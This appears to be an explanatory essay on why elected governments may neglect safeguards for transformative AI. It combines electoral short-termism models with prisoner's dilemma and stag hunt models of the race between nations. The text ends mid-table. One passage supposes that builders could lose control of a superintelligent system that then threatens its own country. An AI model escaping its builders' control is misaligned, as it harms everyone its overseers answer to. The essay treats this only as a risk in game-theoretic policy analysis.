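# Democratic short-termism and the prisoner's dilemma in governing transformative technologies

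## The two claims and the ideas behind them

Democratic short-termism is the tendency many political scientists see in elected governments to favour policies that bring benefits before the next election and delay those that cost money or lose votes now but bring benefits later. The prisoner's dilemma is a puzzle from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In it, each of two parties does better for itself by refusing to cooperate, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Writers on technology policy combine the two ideas to explain why governments might fail to control a transformative technology, one that could change the economy or the balance of power as much as industrialisation or nuclear weapons did. They now mainly have advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in mind.

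The argument rests on two claims and on a third that joins them:

1. The electoral claim: elections shorten policy horizons. A policy horizon is how far ahead the effects reach that a decision-maker takes into account. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, put the usual horizon of elected officials at two to five years.
2. The race claim: nations governing a powerful technology face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by racing ahead, whatever its rivals do, although all would be better off holding back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, apply the game to AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work.
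3. The linking claim: short horizons make the race worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts it this way for AI: cooperation on safety takes years or decades of steady commitment, and elections keep bringing in leaders who care more about competitiveness. Its example is a 2023 US order that made companies share safety details of powerful models with the government, a requirement that disappeared with the change of president.

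Each of these can be true without the others. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, cites US Social Security as a law that favours older voters at the expense of people too young to vote, which involves no foreign rival. A race does not need elections either, since Britain and Russia were competing to build railways towards the Persian-Afghan border in 1903, when Russia had no elected parliament.

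The linking claim is about how shorter time horizons would affect a race, so it could be right even if elected governments are as patient as any other kind. It also doesn't strictly require short-sighted leaders. Jervis observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that decision makers "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". A government may distrust a treaty partner whose current leader is sincere, because someone else could be in office in three years.

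The race can in turn influence domestic politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and AI firms cite foreign rivalry to argue against domestic safeguards, on the view that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any oversight could.

### What counts as short-termism

Short-termism means giving near-term results more weight than the people affected would want on reflection. It usually harms policy investments, which are policies whose costs come now and whose larger benefits come later. For example, a rule that makes companies test AI models before release causes delay and expense at once, but its benefit is preventing a later accident. *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism* (Ogami, 2024), a review of the empirical research, defines short-termism more loosely as any priority for short-term net benefits over long-term ones. The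 first definition includes "on reflection" because some preference for the present is healthy. Thompson counts it as a virtue of democracies that they are less willing than other regimes to sacrifice a living generation to a distant goal.

Thompson also distinguishes what he calls presentism, the neglect of future generations, from imprudence, the neglect of one's own later interests. Imprudence is easier to correct because the people who make the sacrifice also benefit from it. If the worst harms from AI arrive within a decade or two, they will fall largely on people who can vote today, so ignoring those harms would be mostly imprudence.

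Three other things can lead a government to the same decision, and people often mistake them for short-termism. One is reasonable discounting for uncertainty. Suppose a safeguard costs 10 now and has a one-in-twenty chance of preventing a loss of 100 in thirty years. The expected benefit is 5, so even a government that cared as much about that year as about today would turn the safeguard down. John and MacAskill call such discounting rational and propose reducing it with better information about the future. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the long term*, likewise treats the difficulty of predicting long-term effects as a separate obstacle from electoral risk.

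Uncertainty does not always excuse short-termism. Thompson concedes that nobody knows whether people in the remote future will want national parks, but it is safe to assume they will not want toxic chemicals and chronic disease. Elections also cause some of the uncertainty. Voters may reasonably doubt a promised benefit because they expect the next government to cancel it. Ogami cites scholars who think this and other kinds of uncertainty turn voters against long-term policies more than impatience does.

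Capture by lobbies is different again, because a government that bends to an industry may be planning far ahead on the industry's behalf. *Future Publics*, MacKenzie's 2013 doctoral thesis on long-term thinking in democracies, lists powerful actors with short-term interests separately from short electoral cycles. Chatham House, the London policy institute, cites a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. But elections sometimes weaken a lobby's influence. Ogami cites McAlexander and Urpelainen's finding that US politicians with large campaign contributions from oil and gas companies tended to vote against environmental bills, except that they became more likely to vote in favour shortly before an election. Longer terms might simply have given these politicians more years of voting with their donors.

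A government may also decline to pay for protection against an AI catastrophe because it thinks one is very unlikely. That judgment may be badly wrong without being short-sighted. Chatham House points out that governments do not share a basic assessment of the danger, and that private companies control most of the technical testing that might settle the disagreement.

A thought experiment helps to distinguish a short-termist government from one that thinks the odds of harm are too low to justify a safeguard, although nobody can run it on a real cabinet. If the same harm, at the same odds, were due before the next election, the short-termist government would pay for the safeguard, while the other would still refuse.

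### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In 1950, RAND researchers Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. In the AI race, cooperating means holding back until safeguards are ready, and defecting means pressing ahead without them. The game has four payoffs: T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (the "sucker's" payoff) for cooperating alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. The table uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with country A's payoff first in each cell.

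| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by pressing ahead and 3 by holding back. If B presses ahead, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by holding back. So A does better by pressing ahead, or defecting, whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which no player can do better by changing their own move alone. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because even if A were certain that B would hold back, A would still gain by pressing ahead.

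Swapping the two largest payoffs, so that R = 5 and T = 3, makes R greater than T and turns the game into a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or abandon each other to chase a hare.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country now prefers to cooperate if the other does, and to defect if the other defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so what a country should do depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 5p to A and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), so A should cooperate when p is above one third. A would need more trust in B under some other payoffs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, where the stag is worth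 4 and a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, the threshold is three quarters.

The difference matters a great deal in practice, because inspections and reassurance can be enough to secure cooperation in a stag hunt, while a prisoner's dilemma played once requires someone to change the payoffs. It can be hard to tell which game is being played. In 1903, for example, W. G. Nicholson considered a railway to Seistan in a British army memorandum that Jervis quotes. He reasoned that if Britain alone built a line, it would gain a considerable advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would have wasted their money but be otherwise level. He concluded that building was better on balance. Jervis noticed that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

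With the missing cell restored, and if Russia's position was similar, the game was a prisoner's dilemma if the advantage of building alone was worth more than the line cost, and a stag hunt if it was worth less. In a stag hunt, a credible assurance from St Petersburg could have saved both governments the expense. Modellers of AI have a similar dispute over which game fits.

Both tables describe a single round, but governments usually deal with each other repeatedly. The discount factor then matters. It is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period's payoff relative to this one's. At 0.9, a payoff ten periods away counts for about a third of the same payoff today. Axelrod (2000) explains that players who do not know when the game will end can answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so the "shadow of the future" supports cooperation even among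 egoists. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, looked for ways states could lengthen that shadow.

In comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment, the mathematician John Nash observed that a fixed chance of the game ending after each round is equivalent to discounting future payoffs at a fixed rate. A leader who may be voted out by next year, and who cares mainly about results while in office, therefore has reason to give next year less weight.

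However, the linking claim depends on the game having later rounds. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each player does better by defecting, however much it values the future. Chatham House describes the goal of the US-Chinese competition as an AI system that would give the winner an advantage no rival could match. A government that expects such a system to settle the race for good has little reason to be patient, and a longer term of office would not make it hold back.

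### Why AI is a hard case

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the benefits of new technologies tend to be concrete, immediate and easy to assign to someone, while their harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. This pattern is strong in AI. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes the gains from replacing workers with AI as "immediate, countable, and easy to publicize", and says that politicians and managers face a similar temptation. The same mismatch can appear inside government, even one acting in good faith. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that a state can expand its use of AI quickly, whereas protections against abuse need legal authority, independent staff and money, and often come only after a scandal.

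The gravest harms are uncertain and would cross borders. A country that pays for a safeguard bears the whole expense but also protects rivals who paid nothing, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others. Chatham House argues that the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that would open its models and training processes to outsiders.

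Timing makes this harder. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could still control it but knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Businesses have grown up around the technology and people are used to it, so both resist change. An elected government can therefore pass a rule most easily when it has least to show voters for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), AI also moves so fast that a rule written in response to a problem may be out of date when it takes effect.

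Collingridge still saw hope, and recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. The historical record is also better than his dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power as successes, partly because competent organisations run a limited number of facilities with several layers of protection. Pollution control also worked, but countries cleaned up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Acting that late is tolerable only if the damage builds gradually and can be stopped, and people disagree about whether this will be true of AI. According to the article, risks are hardest to manage when their causes are new, when they depend on how people respond to the technology, or when the capabilities involved are broad and poorly defined. General-purpose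 AI seems to fit all of these descriptions. However, a small number of companies build the most capable models, so regulators have fewer developers to monitor.

### The kinds of evidence

Formal models show what would follow if governments had certain payoffs and horizons, but they cannot show that governments have them, and *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Experiments can isolate a cause, such as the expected length of a game, but volunteers playing for small stakes are in a very different position from heads of government. Election and legislative data capture real decisions, but mostly in fields other than AI. Ogami gathered 57 studies, using search terms that included climate change but not AI, and found mixed results on whether politicians avoid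 policy investments as an election approaches. Surveys show what people say they want. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers seven countries, describes a tension between short-term incentives for innovation and lasting public concern about risk, but it measured opinion only once, so it cannot show whether that concern would survive a recession or an election campaign. Governments' decisions on AI are the most direct evidence but probably the hardest to interpret, since a cancelled safeguard looks much the same whether the reason was an approaching election, a lobby, a foreign rival or honest doubt about the danger.

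## Models of how elections shorten a government's horizon

Elections would reward careful planning if voters knew what every policy would do and voted for whichever party served them best over a lifetime. Any argument that elections shorten a government's horizon has to explain why this doesn't happen. In the earliest formal model, the reason is that voters have short memories. Later models assume that voters reason well but cannot see everything a government does, or that the government cannot keep its promises. These explanations suggest different remedies, and longer terms of office would help with only some of these problems.

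### The political business cycle

The Swedish economist Johan Åkerman found in 1947 that short economic cycles in the United States between 1830 and 1945 matched the four-year presidential calendar, but Dubois notes in a review of this research that Åkerman gave no precise cause. William Nordhaus supplied one in 1975 with what Drazen (2001), in *The Political Business Cycle after 25 Years*, calls a "pioneering formal model". Nordhaus's politicians want only to hold office, an assumption that *Macroeconomics and Politics* traces to the economist Anthony Downs. His voters practise retrospective voting, judging a government by what has happened rather than by what it promises, and they remember recent events best.

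The mechanism depends on unemployment falling for a while when prices rise faster than people expected. A standard equation for this is u = u* + λ(e − x), where u is unemployment, u* is unemployment when inflation matches expectations, λ is a positive constant, e is expected inflation, and x is actual inflation. Suppose u* is 5 per cent, λ is 0.5, and people expect the same inflation as last time.

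1. Before the election, people expect 2 per cent inflation. The government stimulates the economy until inflation reaches 6 per cent, and unemployment falls to 5 + 0.5(2 − 6) = 3 per cent. Voters like the jobs more than they mind the prices.
2. After the election, people expect 6 per cent. If inflation stays there, unemployment goes back to 5 per cent, so the country has high inflation and no extra jobs.
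3. To bring inflation down to 2 per cent again, the government has to accept unemployment of 5 + 0.5(6 − 2) = 7 per cent. It does so early in the term, when the next election is furthest away.
4. By the next campaign most voters have forgotten the recession, and the government can start again.

Unemployment averages 5 per cent over the boom and the slump, exactly what it would have been without either.

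A stimulus brings its benefits before its costs, and a policy investment does the reverse, so voters with short memories will reward governments for stimulus and punish them for investment. Nordhaus himself drew the wider conclusion that even a perfect democracy whose voters judge parties on their record "will make decisions biased against future generations" (quoted in Jacobs 2008, *The Politics of When*).

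Jacobs objects that politicians in the model would never accept a loss now for a gain later, whereas some real politicians do. In 1977 the United States enacted what was then its largest peacetime tax increase, worth more than 0.4 per cent of national income a year at first, so that pension contributions would not have to rise again until 2029. The model also works only if voters are fooled in the same way at every election.

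### Voters who cannot see everything

*Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (Rogoff 1990) models voters as rational and does not assume they have short memories. They want a competent government, but they see some kinds of public spending at once and others only after the election. The government knows how competent it is before the voters do.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a capable government can get 12 units of public goods out of the budget and a weak one can get 10. Without an election, the capable government would provide 7 units of visible goods, such as benefit payments, which people notice immediately, and 5 units of goods such as flood defences, whose value shows later. The weak one would provide 6 and 4. Before an election, the weak government could provide 7 visible units by cutting the rest to 3, and voters would mistake it for a capable one. The capable government prevents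 this by providing 9 visible units, which leaves 3 for the rest. To match that, the weak government would have to cut the rest to 1. Politicians in Rogoff's model care about the country as well as about office, so the weak government decides that winning is not worth the damage and stays at 6 and 4.

Voters then correctly identify the capable government and re-elect it. But in the election year the capable government invests 3 units in the future, while the less capable one would invest 4. In AI policy, the visible item might be a subsidised data centre, and the hidden one a public laboratory with the staff to test frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Rogoff was wary of rules against pre-election spending because they could deprive voters of useful information or push politicians into costlier ways of demonstrating their competence.

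Spending on prevention may even make a government look bad. Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) models politicians who have private information about their own motives. In the model, voters are fully rational and certain that the government spends less on preventing disasters than would be good for them, yet they re-elect it at very high rates and would punish a government that spent more.

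If some politicians favour levees because their friends build them, voters have reason to be suspicious of heavy spending on levees, and an honest politician may keep the budget small to avoid looking corrupt. Voters could similarly suspect that someone who proposed an expensive licensing scheme for AI really wanted to protect the biggest companies from new competitors. A longer term in office wouldn't remove that suspicion, but public evidence about what the money buys might.

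Neither model assumes that voters are indifferent to safety. That fits the surveys in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, in which most respondents supported prevention even when it meant higher taxes or less spending on other programmes.

### Plans that governments abandon

A government can also neglect long-term interests when no election is near. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for showing how this can result from time inconsistency, which arises when a plan is best when made but its maker later has reason to abandon it.

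The best-known example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is a flood plain on which it would be better for nobody to build. The government says it will not pay for dams and levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once enough houses are standing, it will be sensible for the government to protect them. So they build, and the army engineers then build the levees.

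A simplified version of their algebra shows where the plan breaks down. Let h be the number of houses, f the amount of flood protection, and S(h, f) the welfare of society. Once the houses exist, the government can no longer affect h, so it increases f until a little more protection adds nothing to welfare:

∂S/∂f = 0

A government that could bind itself beforehand would also count the effect of promised protection on building:

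∂S/∂f + (∂S/∂h)(dh/df) = 0

The added term is negative, because more protection attracts more houses and more houses make society worse off. The best plan therefore includes less protection than the government will later choose.

They applied the same reasoning to inflation, using the equation in the section on Nordhaus but assuming that people anticipate policy. Suppose the government would keep stimulating the economy until inflation reached 6 per cent, the point at which further price rises would do more harm than the extra jobs were worth. Knowing this, everyone expects 6 per cent from the start. Inflation is then 6 per cent but unemployment stays at 5 per cent, so the government doesn't get its pre-election boom.

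The government in Kydland and Prescott's model considers the whole future at every step, and they stress that the failure is "not due to myopia". Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-five Years* that it occurs even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't depend on social conflict either. A president elected for life would face the same temptation in the flood plain example.

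AI policy could easily have this problem. A government might announce that it will shut down any AI system released before safeguards are ready. If a company releases one anyway, and hospitals and banks come to depend on it, a shutdown may do more damage than leaving it running. The company can foresee this, so it has less reason to wait. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology becomes hard to control once people rely on it. Because of time inconsistency, companies may also hurry to reach that point.

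The remedy is a commitment device, a rule or body that makes a plan harder to abandon later. An independent central bank is the standard example. Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough for the public to notice when a government breaks them. They suggested that Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years, which would leave little room for opportunism. For AI, two years is a long time to wait for a correction. They allowed exceptions for emergencies, but in a field that changes this fast, governments might invoke them so often that the rule had little effect.

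Elections make commitment even harder. Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration immediately alters what people expect of policy, and therefore what they do today. A company deciding whether to build an expensive testing facility will look at the opinion polls as well as the law.

### A worked example

In the simplest electoral mechanism, a government may care less about what happens after it leaves office. This can happen even if voters aren't forgetful and politicians keep their promises. Suppose a safety rule for AI imposes a loss of 2 units this term but prevents an expected loss of 6 units after two more elections, so that society benefits overall.

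Now suppose the government counts the loss only if it will still be in power, and has a 0.5 chance of winning each of the two elections before the loss. Its chance of winning both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it values averting the loss at 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. This is less than the cost of 2, so the government does not adopt the rule. A government with a 0.7 chance of winning each election values averting the same loss at 6 × 0.49 = 2.94 and adopts the rule. In general, if C is the cost, B the loss averted, p the chance of winning each election and n the number of elections before the loss, the government acts when B × pⁿ is greater than C. With a cost of 2, a loss of 6 and two elections, p must be above about 0.58.

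| Elections before the loss | Weight of the loss if p = 0.5 | Weight of the loss if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (acts) | 6 (acts) |
| 1 | 3 (acts) | 4.2 (acts) |
| 2 | 1.5 (does not act) | 2.94 (acts) |
| 3 | 0.75 (does not act) | 2.06 (acts, barely) |
| 4 | 0.38 (does not act) | 1.44 (does not act) |

The chance of re-election works like a discount factor. With four-year terms, a 0.5 chance of surviving each election has the same effect as multiplying the value of future benefits by about 0.84 for each year of delay, even if the leader doesn't personally discount the future. The thesis *Low carbon for the long term* makes a similar argument about climate policy, that only governments with a comfortable lead over their rivals can think past the next election.

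In the top row, which matters most for AI, the harm would fall within the current term, so both governments weigh it at 6 and act. Short electoral horizons were a good explanation for neglect when people expected dangerous systems to be thirty years away. If fast AI progress may bring such systems before the next election, a government that still refuses a cheap safeguard probably has some other reason, such as pressure from a lobby or a foreign rival, which a longer term would not remove.

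The government doesn't have to be sure that the loss will come early. Suppose the government with a 0.5 chance of winning each election thinks there is a probability q that the loss falls this term, and otherwise expects it after two elections. It weighs the loss at 6q + 1.5(1 − q), which exceeds 2 if q is above one ninth. The electoral explanation therefore holds in this example only if the government is almost 90 per cent confident that the loss will come late.

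This has two limits. A rule that takes three years to have any effect won't prevent a harm due in two. A government will also take the whole loss into account only if it cares about the victims or expects voters to hold it responsible. Voters may not do so if the accident is complicated and a private company caused it.

### Jacobs's three conditions

The arithmetic also assumes that a government which wants a rule can get it through. Jacobs, who studied pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States for *Governing for the Long Term*, identified three conditions for policy investment:

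1. Electoral safety. The government can impose costs now without a serious risk that voters will throw it out. Jacobs attributes that risk to the scarcity of voters' attention.
2. Expected long-term returns. Decision makers broadly agree that the policy will pay off. As Boston (2014) explains in *Governing for the Future*, it helps if the design makes it hard for later politicians to exploit the policy for their own ends.
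3. The capacity to overcome organised opponents. The groups that would bear the costs either accept the bargain or are unable to stop it.

Finnegan (2019), in *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, treats all three as necessary. Boston says only that investment is less likely if one is missing.

Electoral safety alone is not enough to make a government impose costs early, as Margaret Thatcher's 1986 pension reform showed. She had a huge majority and a divided opposition, but according to Jacobs she still delayed most of the costs, with cuts to earnings-related pensions that took full effect only in 2010. Presidents Carter and Reagan had modest poll ratings and faced many people in Congress who could block them, yet the US reforms of 1977 and 1983 imposed large costs immediately. Jacobs maintains that all three leaders had some protection from voters,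 since a crisis or public inattention can provide it, just as a big lead can.

He explains the difference by whether organised groups could shift the cost to someone else. Businesses and unions often look further ahead than voters do, because the next election means little to them. But a group with a long-term problem would rather push it onto others than pay to solve it. Under Thatcher, the groups close to the government could push the burden onto future pensioners. In the United States, power was so dispersed that each group could block the others, and paying early became their best option.

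If Jacobs is right, checks and balances can help long-term policy, although people usually blame them for gridlock. An AI company that could face expensive accidents might prefer a law limiting its liability to a rule requiring safety tests, because the law would shift the cost of accidents to future victims. If insurers and consumer groups are strong enough to block that law, the company has more reason to accept the tests. The second condition looks harder to meet for AI than for pensions, because actuaries can count future pensioners decades ahead, but nobody can forecast AI accidents that way.

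Finnegan looked for institutions that make the conditions easier to meet. Proportional representation makes governments electorally safer, partly because they lose fewer seats when their vote falls slightly and partly because voters find it harder to tell which coalition partner to blame. Regular bargaining between government and industry lets ministers compensate the losers. He found stricter climate policies in rich democracies that had more of both, but consumers in those countries also bore a larger share of the costs relative to producers. A government safe enough to protect the future can also impose the costs on people who are poorly placed to object.

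### Parties that outlive their leaders

Political parties can lengthen a government's horizon. A prime minister may be gone in three years, but the party hopes to contest elections in thirty years, so it has reason to restrain leaders who would damage its reputation.

The safety-rule example partly supports this reply. A leader who loses the next election usually doesn't return to office, which is why the leader's chance of being in office after two elections was only 0.25. But a party can lose the first election and win the second. If its chance of winning each election is 0.5, whether or not it is already in office, its chance of governing when the loss occurs is also 0.5. It therefore weighs the loss at 3 and adopts the rule that its leader would have rejected.

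Alesina and Spear (1987), in *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition*, treat a party as a sequence of overlapping generations of candidates, each with a limited horizon. The current leader's interests generally conflict with those of the party, which includes future candidates. Alesina and Spear suggest that transfers between the generations can ease or even resolve this conflict. For example, younger politicians might offer a retiring leader an honoured position or support for a favourite cause in exchange for not leaving them with problems to fix.

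The reply therefore holds best where the party organisation can reward and discipline its leaders, and where voters blame the party as well as the person. It is weaker where candidates raise their own money and build personal followings, as many do in the United States. Power-sharing can also help. Ogami cites the political scientist Johannes Lindvall's argument that a party that expects to keep a place in government, or at least a veto, can accept sacrifices now with less fear that its successors will turn the policy against it.

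Reputation also depends on voters connecting a harm with the decision that caused it. If they blame whoever is in office when an AI system fails, a party that refused a safeguard eight years earlier may be in opposition and gain from the accident. A party that adopted the safeguard will have trouble claiming credit for preventing a disaster that voters never saw.

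## Models of the AI race between nations

Even a government that faces no elections might neglect AI safeguards for fear that a rival will build a powerful system first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report published in a journal in 2016, contains the first formal model of this problem. Later modellers mostly agree that rivalry makes AI more dangerous, but they disagree about whether the race between nations is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and therefore about what it would take to stop it.

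### Trading safety for speed

In the 2013 model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

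A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, the winner depends mostly on capability, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. A reckless team can only cause a disaster if it wins, so a team has less reason to be careful when it is one of five, with a one-in-five chance of winning, than when it is one of two, with an even chance. The table shows the calculated chance of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2.

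| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More information makes a disaster more likely, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Less enmity between teams makes a disaster much less likely. With five teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, halving enmity reduces the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

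More teams usually make the race riskier, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies and also finds that each one races harder as their number grows. A company that speeds up gets all of the commercial advantage but bears only part of the added danger. In Gan's main example, three companies take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that this takes 18 months when they race. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, it would take 69 months.

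Secrecy may not be safer, though. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. In Gan's own model, companies that immediately published every advance would slow down, because none could get ahead. Learning that a rival is close behind may be dangerous, but much less so if both sides have the same knowledge.

### RAND's model

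The teams in the 2013 model decide how carefully to build, but they can't decide whether to race. Abraham and colleagues wanted to know when a country would choose to hurry. They assume the following:

- Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk.
- Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people.
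- The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B.
- If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x of coming first, but x is less than a half. If both choose the same pace, their chances are equal.
- If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger.
- Both countries have the same information and the same beliefs about the risks.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2.

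| Outcome for one country | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| It alone accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Its rival alone accelerates | 3 | 1 |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, but when c is 3, it does better by keeping to the baseline as long as its rival does too. Although the title mentions only a prisoner's dilemma, the model can be read either way, depending on how large the danger is relative to the prize.

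In the model, a country always does better by accelerating if its rival does, because the full cost c applies as soon as one country accelerates and a second adds no further danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. If the second country's acceleration reduced each side's payoff by more than 2 extra units in the example, that country would do better to hold back.

In this model, somebody develops AGI even at the baseline pace, so the model can't show whether two countries would agree not to build it. A RAND follow-up, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds dangers that accumulate over time and finds that they could make cooperation on nonproliferation possible.

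### Arguments for a stag hunt

People who think a treaty is hopeless often argue that the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would gain a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind might never catch up, so each side would be too tempted to break an agreement. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premise about military advantage but argue that it makes racing self-defeating.

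Katzke and Futerman describe three dangers. If one country's AI project could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have a reason to attack before the system was ready. If the builders lost control of a system that powerful, it would threaten their own country as much as any other. If they kept control, a handful of people could dominate the rest of their country, so an American project might destroy the democracy it was supposed to defend. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a country would race only if it expected its rival to.

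In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (their printed table swaps these two numbers). With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance of China building one if it holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement could change this decision only by reducing the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

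In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) revise a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's payoff is 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They first lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because such a race makes catastrophes more likely, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser, so a country no longer gains anything by racing against a rival that holds back.

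But it doesn't lose anything either, and it still does better by racing if its rival races. So far the argument has produced only a tie. To break it, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation has benefits of its own and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They also set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory, though including it would strengthen their case.

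Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, measure how bad a catastrophe has to be before a pause is in a country's own interest. They assume that a country which races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe −C. For two equally capable countries in a contest where the winner takes everything, their formulas give these results when there is little uncertainty about the technology:

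- If C is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt.
- If C is above about 8.9, each country pauses even if its rival races.

Many people would consider a catastrophe that could include human extinction far more than nine times as bad as victory is good. On that view, neither country needs a treaty to make it pause. If governments are racing anyway, they probably put the risk of catastrophe well below 15 per cent, or don't think about extinction in this way.

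The results are less encouraging when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both chose the same pace, and C is 2. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, but the country behind races whatever the leader does, because cutting corners is its only real hope of winning. A treaty would therefore have to give the country behind a reason to stop racing.

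### The threshold between the two games

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, gives the simplest version of the argument. It responds to Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but Ash argued that building superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that waits can't retaliate. Ash thought this would defeat any agreement unless the chance of catastrophe was well over half.

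In the post's model, winning the race safely is worth W, losing it is worth −W, and a catastrophe is worth −D to both sides. If neither side builds, both get 0. Whoever wins causes a catastrophe with probability p. A country that builds alone therefore expects (1 − p)W − pD. It prefers this to mutual restraint only if

(1 − p)W − pD > 0

W > p(W + D)

p < W/(W + D)

If W is 1 and D is 9, the threshold is 1/10. The table gives the payoffs above and below this threshold, using the same letters as the general prisoner's dilemma.

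| Outcome for one country | Formula | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
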